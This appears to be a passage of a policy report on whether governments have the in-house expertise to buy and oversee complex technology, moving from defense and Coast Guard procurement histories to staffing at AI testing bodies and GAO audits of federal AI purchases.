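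The Army wanted vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough to travel in a C-130 transport plane. Their armor would be thin, so they would survive by using the network to find the enemy first. Most of the technology was immature when development began in 2003. The vehicles grew heavier, the planned software roughly tripled to 95 million lines of code, and the program's estimated cost rose from about $90 billion to about $160 billion by 2006.

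Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in April 2009, and the rest of the program ended soon afterward. The Army had spent between $18 billion and $20 billion, depending on the count, and got a few sensors and small robots. Gates said that the vehicles did not reflect what soldiers had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also complained that the contract's fee structure gave the government little leverage over costs.

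The idea that information could replace armor came from the Army, not the integrator, and the Army might have written the same requirements even with twice as many engineers. But the contract made it harder for the Army to change its mind. Congressional auditors warned in 2007 that Army officials were working so closely with the integrator that they could become invested in their joint decisions and therefore less able to judge them. NASA's managers got into a similar position with Starliner.

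### Deepwater

The Coast Guard went further than the Army in giving contractors control. Its Deepwater program was to replace or modernize most of its ships and aircraft over more than 20 years. The program's cost rose from $17 billion to $24 billion after the attacks of September 2001. In 2002 the Coast Guard handed the program to a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The joint venture decided what mix of ships, planes and electronics the Coast Guard needed, gave much of the work to its own parent companies, and certified that many of the results met the requirements.

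Its first ships were old 110-foot patrol boats that the shipyard Bollinger lengthened to 123 feet. The hulls buckled, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard withdrew all eight converted boats from service. It later tried to recover about $96 million for them. The Justice Department then sued Bollinger, alleging that the company had given the Coast Guard an inflated figure for the strength of the hulls. Bollinger settled in 2015 for $8.5 million without admitting liability. A buyer able to calculate the hull strength itself would not have had to rely on the shipyard's figure.

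The Coast Guard did have the necessary knowledge for a much larger ship, the National Security Cutter. Before construction began, its own engineers warned that the structure might crack long before the end of its planned 30-year life. The department's inspector general reported in January 2007 that the program's managers went ahead anyway, and the Coast Guard later had to pay to strengthen the first ships. As at NASA before the loss of Columbia, the people with the technical knowledge could not stop the work.

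In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over as integrator. It then held a competition for a new patrol boat based on a proven Dutch design. Bollinger won and has since delivered more than 50 boats, which the Coast Guard generally regards as a success. Because the same shipyard had done badly under the earlier arrangement, this is unusually good evidence that the buyer matters. The comparison is imperfect, since building a proven design is easier than lengthening an old hull. The Coast Guard has also had failures since it took charge. It ordered a heavy icebreaker in 2019 for delivery in 2024, but by 2025 it did not expect the ship until about 2030.

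### Limits on integrators, and more staff

Congress responded to both programs. In 2006 it barred lead systems integrators on major defense programs, with some exceptions, from having a direct financial interest in the individual systems they helped to buy. In January 2008 it prohibited the Pentagon from appointing new integrators for major systems after October 2010. It put a similar ban on the Coast Guard in 2010.

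These limits are relevant to a joint AI project. If a government asked one frontier developer to coordinate the others' work, that company would in effect be a lead systems integrator with an interest in choosing its own models.

The Pentagon also started to rebuild its acquisition workforce. Congress created a fund for hiring and training in 2008, and in 2009 Gates announced plans to add 20,000 acquisition staff, partly by turning contractors' jobs into government ones. The workforce grew from about 126,000 in 2008 to about 153,000 in 2015. These figures use a narrower definition of the workforce than those for the 1990s. The Pentagon missed its targets in several fields, including engineering and contracting.

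Results did improve for a while. According to a Pentagon review published in 2016, annual cost growth on major contracts had fallen from 9.1 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent, the lowest in 30 years. Better staff may explain part of this, but Congress had also begun to require more independent cost estimates in 2009, and tight budgets after 2011 left less money for ambitious new programs. Delivery remained slow, however, and in 2025 congressional auditors calculated that the typical major program would take almost 12 years to deliver its first usable equipment.

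By 2026 the Pentagon was cutting civilian staff again. The agency that audits defense contracts repeatedly asked for exemptions from a hiring freeze and warned that without them it could miss violations and lose money, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026).

### The Navy's reactors

The strongest example of in-house knowledge helping the government is the Naval Reactors program, which the Navy runs jointly with NNSA, the agency that got the uranium building wrong. The program supplies the nuclear power plants for American submarines and aircraft carriers. Contractors operate its laboratories and build its equipment, much as they do in the weapons program.

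The difference is mostly in the federal staff. Hyman Rickover, the engineer and naval officer who led the program from its start in the late 1940s until 1982, chose his engineers personally and trained them in reactor design. He posted representatives in the contractors' plants who reported directly to him. His headquarters staff made the important technical decisions and expected the companies to defend their recommendations in detail. By law, his successors serve eight-year terms, long enough to deal with the results of their decisions.

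Rickover's staff could also redirect the work. In the early 1950s they had Westinghouse develop a reactor cooled by pressurized water and had General Electric develop one cooled by liquid sodium. They put the water-cooled reactor in the submarine Nautilus, which went to sea under nuclear power in 1955, and the sodium-cooled one in the Seawolf. The sodium plant worked, but it leaked and was hard to repair, so the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one after less than two years of service. A buyer that had left the choice to General Electric might have kept trying to fix the leaks.

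The program says it has never had a reactor accident in more than 70 years of operation. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to assess the details, but they would probably have noticed a serious release of radiation. It is less clear that other agencies could copy the method. Naval Reactors has improved one basic type of reactor over seven decades, with steady funding and strong support in Congress, and Rickover was an exceptional and often very difficult man. Its expertise also does not extend to the whole ship. The Navy's first Columbia-class submarine is more than a year late, largely because of late parts and shipyard problems.

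### Other explanations

A buyer who knows a lot can also ask for too much. In 2020 the Navy ordered the Constellation frigate from the American shipyard of Fincantieri, an Italian company. To save time and money, the Navy chose a design already in service with European navies and expected to keep about 85 percent of it. Navy engineers then demanded so many changes, often to meet stricter American standards for surviving damage, that less than 15 percent remained. The shipyard started construction in 2022 with the design unfinished. By 2024 the first ship was three years late, and in November 2025 the Navy canceled four of the six it had ordered.

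The Navy knows far more about warships than NNSA knew about its uranium building, so ignorance of the technology can't be the main cause of the frigate's problems. In 1962 the Defense Science Board worried about officials who tell contractors exactly what to do, and the frigate is a good example of that practice. But the Navy also evaluated the work badly. Congressional auditors found that it measured progress largely by how many design documents the shipyard had finished and paid too little attention to their quality. In December 2025 the Navy chose a design for its next frigate based on the National Security Cutter, whose structure had worried the Coast Guard's engineers two decades earlier.

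Changing requirements therefore explain most of the frigate's trouble and part of the Army's, but very little of the trouble at Y-12. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) cites an independent study that found only about 10 percent of the planned space and equipment depended on the size of the nuclear stockpile. The rest was for basic uranium processing, which the country would need whatever happened to arms control.

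Immature technology and unstable budgets were causing overruns long before the staff cuts of the 1990s. In a 1962 book based on a study of 12 weapons programs, the economists Merton Peck and Frederick Scherer blamed rising costs on technical uncertainty, unrealistic planning and a lack of urgency. They even thought that weapons programs employed too many technical people. A 1983 Air Force study of 109 programs found that large unplanned changes in funding or schedule were the main cause of growing costs and delays. If overruns were common when the Pentagon had many more buyers, the staff cuts can't fully explain later overruns.

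A government with enough expertise should be able to recognize immature technology and wait. The Army began Future Combat Systems before most of the technology was ready, and engineers who understood the software might have warned it. Whether anyone would have listened depended on politics, because the program was the Army leadership's main plan for its future. Officials with doubts would have had to oppose their own chiefs as well as the contractors.

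The effects of weak competition are harder to separate from those of government ignorance. The Pentagon counted 51 large aerospace and defense contractors in the early 1990s and five by the 2020s. GAO reports that people involved in the Department of Energy's cleanup program have worried about whether prices are fair because so few companies compete for the work. Kettl would count weak competition as a reason for the government to have more expertise, not as a rival explanation. Naval Reactors buys many of its main components from a single supplier and still gets reactors that work, though outsiders can't easily tell whether it pays too much for them.

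## How much AI expertise governments hold

The Navy's reactor program employs engineers who know enough about reactor design to argue with its contractors. Nobody has published a count of the officials who could do the same with AI developers. The available figures come from job advertisements, hiring targets, budgets and the staff numbers of a few specialist offices, and they group together people with very different skills.

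### Four kinds of expertise

Suppose a tax agency wants a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions. The staff who work with it need to know how to use AI, including what it tends to get wrong and when to check its answers. The official who buys it has to manage an AI contract, which means settling who owns the data, what the agency pays if demand doubles, and what happens when the company replaces the model. Someone has to test the chatbot by writing questions that would expose its faults and working out whether a bad answer was a fluke. The company that made the underlying model also has people who know how to train one. They choose the data, keep many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and notice when a training run is going wrong.

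The tax agency can do without people who train models. A government that directed a developer's research would find that much harder, because it would have to judge many proposals about training. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that people who have never done anything similar would judge these proposals badly. Experience of testing models is only a partial substitute, because a tester can show that a model will explain how to make a bomb but usually has to rely on the developer to find out why and choose a remedy.

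### What job listings can reveal

The most detailed public figures for the United States come from job advertisements. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 technical job listings that the federal government had posted since 2016. Only about 1,600 of them, just under 3 percent, mentioned AI. The annual number rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, around 8 percent of that year's technical listings. Between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026, the government posted 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise.

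The drop after 2024 may be less steep than it looks, because the figure of 160 covers only full-time jobs and the figure of 318 may include others. Federal hiring of all kinds was also falling.

The number of job listings doesn't show how many AI experts a government employs, because one listing can lead to several hires or none, and the total doesn't account for people who have left. It misses a statistician already on staff who has built machine-learning models for ten years, but may include a job whose advertisement mentions AI mainly to attract better applicants. Brookings also found that some recent advertisements for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption never mentioned AI or technology. The count leaves out contractors' employees, and it misses much of the intelligence agencies' recruiting, which they do through their own channels.

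Even so, the listings give a rough idea of scale. If each of the 1,600 had led to one hire who stayed, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of the government's roughly two million civilian staff. Existing staff who taught themselves AI would raise the share, and departures would lower it.

### The hiring surge and the dismissals

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to hire "AI and AI-enabling" talent. "AI-enabling" was broad enough to include project managers, trainers, and people who understood the legal consequences of misusing AI. According to Brookings, a task force expected the hiring surge to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and planned another 500 hires between September 2024 and September 2025. The White House counted more than 200 hires by July 2024, fairly close to the first target. The surge had little time to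 reach the second because President Trump froze most federal hiring on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Agencies had used faster hiring procedures for nearly a third of their AI listings, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings. But new federal employees serve a probationary period of up to three years, during which agencies can dismiss them fairly easily. When the mass dismissals began in February 2025, many of the surge's recruits were still on probation. Firings and resignations eventually reduced the federal workforce by about 250,000 people, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026).

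The government also lost more experienced technologists. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, closed 18F, a small team that built digital services and advised agencies on buying software. The administration turned the U.S. Digital Service, the White House's technology team, into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led at first. In February 2025, 21 of the team's staff, including engineers and data scientists, resigned together. Most people in the two groups were not AI specialists, but they knew how software projects go wrong, which is a large part of knowing how to buy AI.

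Brookings says it is unclear how much of the new AI talent the government lost. The overall figure of 250,000 departures is little help in estimating this. If half of the surge's first 250 or so recruits had left, they would have made up only one in 2,000 of those departures.

Reports of planned cuts are an unreliable guide to actual losses. In February 2025, Axios reported that all probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including those at the US AI Safety Institute, expected to lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and concluded that the AI Safety Institute was "effectively done for". But the AI Safety Institute survived under a new name and was still testing models in 2026.

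Cuts to ordinary staff can also weaken an agency's control over AI. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October 2026 that job cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what an AI system does (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The people who do this checking may know nothing about machine learning, since catching a mistake in a farm loan application mainly requires an understanding of farm loans.

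### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022 to spread the use of AI through the armed forces. In the first half of 2025, the office lost many of its senior leaders and technical staff. Nearly everyone in the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers within the office, resigned that spring. The team had built tools for urgent military problems, and most of its members probably had little trouble finding other jobs.

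In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year and said much of the office's work duplicated what was done elsewhere. The office had been developing ways to test weapons that use AI, although most of its employees were not AI specialists. The Army, Navy and Air Force still run their own tests, so the Pentagon kept most of its ability to test weapons but lost much of its independent check on the results.

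The number of AI specialists at the National Security Agency (NSA) is not public. The agency has employed many mathematicians and computer scientists for decades, and it opened a center for AI security in 2023, so it may well have more AI expertise than any civilian agency. It may also have lost some of that expertise. News reports in 2025 said that it planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs, but did not say how many of those jobs involved AI.

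Any estimate of what the US government knows about AI is therefore uncertain, and probably too low. Other agencies can draw on some of this hidden expertise. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a task force on national security risks with experts from the NSA, the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, but that count doesn't show how many experts they contribute or how much time those experts spend on the work.

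The Department of Energy's national laboratories are another large source of expertise. They have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and scientists at Argonne National Laboratory have used one to train language models for scientific research, though on a much smaller scale than frontier developers do. Most of the laboratories' scientists work for management and operating contractors, so they are not strictly in-house experts. But they mostly work for one government sponsor and do not sell AI models, so they are better placed than another AI company to advise on a developer's claims.

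### The American testing center

The US center for testing frontier models, now called CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies update their technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, therefore puts the center's funding at about $15 million a year.

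NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six small teams, which cover subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents, but gives no headcount. The budget can be used to estimate it roughly. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, and adds allowances for other expenses, outside contracts and computing. At those rates, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which is consistent with an American center of around 30 people. The center could have more if other agencies lend it staff. None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

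Transformer reports that the center's few dozen staff are widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Among them is its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But each departure can weaken a group this small. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the center has about 30 staff, that is a tenth of them.

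The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that it did so after officials realized Burns had worked there. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to CyberScoop, and ABC News reported in November that the center still had no permanent director.

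A government has good reason to worry about officials' ties to the companies they examine. But nearly everyone who has helped train a frontier model learned how at one of a few companies. A government that disqualifies applicants who have worked at these companies will find it very hard to hire anyone with that experience.

Several people have proposed a larger budget. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, while a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. That comparison is less persuasive because testing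 a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### Britain's start with one researcher

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to lead the British government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join the government that April.

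The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience at the frontier of AI. After 11 weeks it had more than 50 years, which it suggested was a tenfold increase in the state's capacity, Computer Weekly reported. By its second progress report, the research team had tripled in size and had 150 years of combined experience (Hogarth, *Frontier AI Taskforce*). The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). After almost a year in government, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026).

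Combined years of experience are an odd measure of a team's knowledge. Ten people with five years each score higher than two people with twenty each, although those two might be better at spotting an error that everyone else had missed. The later headcounts are easier to interpret, and they show that a government can build a serious testing team from almost nothing in under three years.

Money helped the British AI Security Institute, which reports funding of £66 million a year (roughly $88 million). ABC News describes its budget as about eight times that of its American counterpart, while Transformer, which includes the American center's loan, puts it at almost six times. The British institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

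Its leaders have worked in both government and AI companies. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister, and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Having him sell it allowed Britain to deal with the conflict of interest without losing him.

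It is less clear how much the institute's staff know about training frontier models. The New York Times reports that they do not receive information about how the companies train their top models, but the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true, since a company can explain how it built a model's safeguards without revealing its data or its most valuable training methods. Some staff also know about training from previous jobs.

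### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. When the Commission set up the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The office had more than 125 in 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. But it had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

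In 2026 the European Commission told the European Parliament that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The other hundred or so include people who promote AI research or handle international relations, so far fewer than 140 could question a developer about its model. Cybersecurity specialists can judge well whether a company protects its models from theft, but they may know little about why a model behaves as it does.

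The European Commission's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit had 71 staff in total when it began enforcing new AI Act rules in 2026, and it expected to add about 40 posts to them in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission would still be well short of that number after the new hires.

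One of the early recruits to the safety unit in Brussels, Friederike Grosse-Holz, came from the British institute in London. When governments recruit from each other, the total number of experts in public service stays the same.

The office has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, since it can enforce the law, but it has only a few dozen technical specialists. The British institute has more than twice as many but no regulatory power. Neither has everything it would need to make its own decisions about a frontier model and have a company follow them.

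### Beside one developer's research staff

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their research staffs, but their technical reports give some idea. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists 3,295 authors, compared with about 1,350 for the first Gemini report less than two years earlier.

| Group | People | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | About 20–35 | Estimate from its budget |
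| UK AISI | More than 100 | Technical staff |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | More than 40 | All staff, most with technical backgrounds |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 models | 3,295 | Authors of the technical report |

Counting the listed authors overstates the size of Google's research team, because the list includes people who worked on data centers, products and safety, and some who probably contributed only briefly. But even if only one in ten were researchers who understood how to train the model, there would be about 330 of them, three times the British institute's technical staff and about ten times the likely size of the American center. Google is also only one of the companies these bodies examine.

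A government can be a smart buyer without employing as many experts as a developer, because challenging an analysis takes far fewer people than producing it. A hundred capable testers may be enough to examine several companies' models if the companies cooperate. A team of thirty has to choose which dangers to study, and could easily be busy with one model when another company releases a new one.

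### Plenty of users, very few trainers

Many people in government use AI, but they can do so without knowing how to judge whether a new model is safe. In 2025, 41 US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings, though some of the growth came from clearer instructions on what to report. In Britain, DSIT reports that 27 percent of civil servants, and 57 percent of its own staff, estimate that AI tools save them an hour or more a week.

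Governments also have plenty of contract managers, many of them in the Pentagon's acquisition workforce. Very few of them can have much experience with AI, though, and agencies increasingly need contract managers who do. Agencies identified the developer for fewer than half of the AI uses they reported in 2025. Contractors had a role in about 63 percent of the uses with an identified developer, and in 72 percent of those already in full use. Among projects still in preparation, contractors and government staff each did about half of the work.

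Brookings sees two possible explanations for that difference. Agencies may be getting better at building their own AI, so the newer projects rely less on outsiders. Or they may be able to build a prototype but need a company to turn it into something thousands of people can use. The second would be more worrying, because agencies would have to supervise contractors at the stage when mistakes affect the public. The figures don't show which is right, because so many agencies left out the details.

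People who can test frontier models are scarce. The British, European and American bodies probably have fewer than 200 in total, and several other countries, including Japan, Canada and Singapore, also have institutes. Governments worldwide openly employ perhaps a few hundred. Secret agencies and national laboratories could employ many more, particularly in cybersecurity and nuclear weapons, where governments have long had specialists that the AI companies lack.

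Governments employ almost no one who currently trains frontier models. The main exceptions are at state-backed research institutes. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B, one of the largest publicly downloadable models at the time. It was competitive with some of the leading companies' models, though weaker than the best. Falcon showed that a government with enough money can assemble a team to train a large model, but the best models are now far more capable.

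The American and British testing bodies probably have at most a few dozen people who have helped train a leading model, and those people no longer train models. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before it released ChatGPT, and later founded a research group that developed early tests of dangerous abilities in models. That experience is excellent preparation for running a testing program, but it would be less help in deciding whether a company should change how it trains its next model, because training methods have changed a lot since 2021 and companies keep many of the newer ones secret.

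## What audits of government AI purchases found

The number of experts a government employs doesn't show how well it buys. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an audit published in April 2026, examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA). The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Commerce Department.

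Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had too little access to technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers. GAO found five other problems at every agency: defining requirements, testing, data rights, slow procedures and unclear prices. This unanimity is less striking than it sounds, because the auditors started with problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them into six, and then confirmed that every agency had all six. Officials whose projects have gone badly also have a reason to blame a shortage of staff.

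GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover many types of AI and contract, so they can't show how common any problem is. The auditors also didn't compare purchases that had enough experts with those that had too few. But the cases do show what officials were able to do at each stage, and sometimes why they failed.

### Asking for the right thing

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a second audit from October 2026, describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Maven uses AI to pick out objects in military imagery, including possible targets for people to assess. At first the Pentagon paid for it without well-defined requirements. Maven's managers wanted vendors to work in short cycles, delivering something every week, but found they couldn't hold a company to weekly deliveries that its contract didn't define.

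The Pentagon had put off writing requirements so that it could get the new tools as quickly as possible, so ignorance was not the main cause of the gaps in its contracts. In Bajari and Tadelis's theory, a buyer can sensibly leave gaps in a contract and pay to fill them later. But Maven's officials said they learned only from experience what their early contracts had lacked, so they probably hadn't known how much the gaps would cost.

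Agencies sometimes get AI they didn't ask for. GSA, for example, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. An agency can get new technology quickly this way, but if the contract has no terms about AI, the agency has little protection against unexpected costs or "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought a tool that used aerial images to assess damage to buildings after a disaster, but didn't obtain the right to share the results with state governments and other federal agencies. A good contract lawyer would have been more useful here than someone who could train a model. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting on data rights with their lawyers and contracting staff, and still wanted more training afterward. These cases support Kelman's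 view that buying requires skills of its own.

### Judging what companies offer

The clearest example of the smart-buyer problem in the audit is Veterans Affairs, which uses an AI system to help assess veterans' benefits claims. Officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor, which they attributed to their limited technical expertise. Without good criteria, an agency can compare prices and presentations but has no reliable way to tell which system will handle real claims best.

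Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, which uses machine learning to detect unusual activity on computer networks, had a milder version of the problem. It relied on experts to check the vendor's work but had trouble getting enough of their time, and its purchasing fell behind schedule.

Veterans Affairs did better with a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials evaluated it well and concluded that it didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. They dropped it in January 2023, before it went into regular use. But nobody wrote down what they had learned, even though the department has several other AI projects for preventing suicide.

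FEMA's staff also noticed important faults in their damage-assessment tool. It had difficulty telling different types of homes apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about these faults but kept no record of them. GAO found that FEMA had decided to use the same vendor for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere in the country could have relied on the tool without knowing its weaknesses. By February 2026 FEMA had stopped using it.

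Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA had no policy requiring officials to record lessons from AI purchases, and officials at all five agencies said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI. The four agencies have agreed to change their policies. Recording lessons is probably the cheapest improvement available, since they come from purchases the government has already paid for. But a written record only partly substitutes for experts, because someone still has to recognize that an old lesson applies to a new product.

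### Changing the work after signing

Another FEMA project used generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing the damage from future disasters. FEMA couldn't award a new contract in time to meet its deadlines, so it bought the service through an existing one, which limited the terms it could add. As a result, it couldn't require the vendor to test the product after the award and use the results to improve it. FEMA has since retired this tool too.

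FEMA's officials knew they wanted more testing but lacked time, so additional AI experts would not have solved the problem. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval, and that by then an agency is no longer buying anything innovative. Like the purchasing officials in Punjab, FEMA's staff might have got better results from the same knowledge if the rules had let them act on it.

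### Where officials bought well

The Army wanted AI to help the crew of its planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets. It received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and began looking for a cheaper type of license.

Rejecting an outrageous price was sound buying, but it is one of a buyer's easier tasks. Deciding whether a $30,000 license is a bargain takes much more knowledge. Army officials working on another AI project said government buyers often underestimate costs because they count the cost of training a model but forget the computing needed to run it for years.

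Maven is better evidence that a buyer can learn. Its managers assembled teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers and security experts. They tried out several companies' products under small contracts before committing to larger ones. They wrote more specific terms on data rights into later contracts and began adding measures of how well a model must perform. They also estimated future costs by studying what the AI had cost over time. By the time of the audit, Maven had been running for more than eight years, much longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier.

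GSA runs a platform called USAi, which gives other agencies access to models from several companies. Its staff repeatedly run the same tests on the leading models, partly to find out whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA was turning USAi into a paid service and promising to handle purchasing and testing for the agencies that use it. One competent team can do this for dozens of agencies, which makes good use of scarce experts. But GSA tests models on chat and office work, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can safely help assess disability claims.

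### The purchasing rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for buying AI in a memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). Agencies must plan purchases with people who have different kinds of expertise, and test the products on offer as far as practicable before choosing one. When agencies run their own evaluations, they must use data that the vendor can't see, to keep the vendor from tuning its product to the test. The 44 contracts that GAO read are all older than the memorandum, so they aren't evidence of whether the rules work.

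The rules are weaker on redirecting a vendor's work. Contracts must let an agency monitor a system regularly, but OMB only encourages agencies to require that vendors correct unacceptable behavior or return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. An agency could therefore follow every binding rule and still have no contractual right to get the earlier version of its chatbot back if a new one is worse.

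A rule requiring agencies to consult experts doesn't provide those experts. Brookings found that over 85 percent of the deployed AI uses with the greatest effect on people's rights or safety lacked some of the risk-management information OMB requires. Some agencies may have done the tests without filling in the forms, but outsiders have to rely on the forms.

The memorandum makes large exceptions for the intelligence agencies and for AI that forms part of a national security system. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 that mentioned AI in their descriptions. The government had committed $7.2 billion to them, and they could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value. Some of its purchases, such as ordinary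 office tools, fall under OMB's rules, and much of the potential value may never be spent. But most of that value is in the department where the rules have the biggest gaps, and only four of GAO's 13 cases came from that department.

The Pentagon applies its own principles for safe and trustworthy AI unevenly. For its October 2026 audit, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The Pentagon office responsible for the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

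### How the government buys frontier models

Civilian agencies mostly get frontier models through government-wide deals that GSA negotiates under its OneGov program. GSA signed the first ones with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, at nominal prices. Under the newer deals, agencies pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The Pentagon made its own agreements.

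| Buyer and seller | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| GSA and OpenAI | August 2025 | $1 per agency |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | July 2025 | Up to $200 million for each company |
| GSA and OpenAI | September 2026 | Half price for use until the end of 2028, no minimum |
| GSA and Anthropic | October 2026 | 40 percent off for use, no minimum |
| GSA and Google | Offer due to end in November 2026 | $0.47 per agency |

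The OneGov deals have advantages for a buyer with little expertise. An agency can try several models for very little money, and because there is no minimum purchase, it can stop using one at any time. OpenAI said that over a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT when it signed its new deal (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

A company may sell cheaply to get customers used to its product, so the low prices don't necessarily show that the government negotiated well. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that agencies had come to depend on the promotional prices by the time the first deals were expiring. Charging by use also makes costs hard to predict. The research firm Gartner says that vendors don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, so an agency may struggle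 to check its invoice.

GSA also wrote a standard contract clause for language models and put it into effect around the start of October 2026, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. An early draft would have given the government a license to use a company's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The June version dropped this and let companies leave trade secrets out of the documents they must provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A customer can usually do without a developer's trade secrets, but they probably include the training methods a government would need to understand to direct the developer's research.

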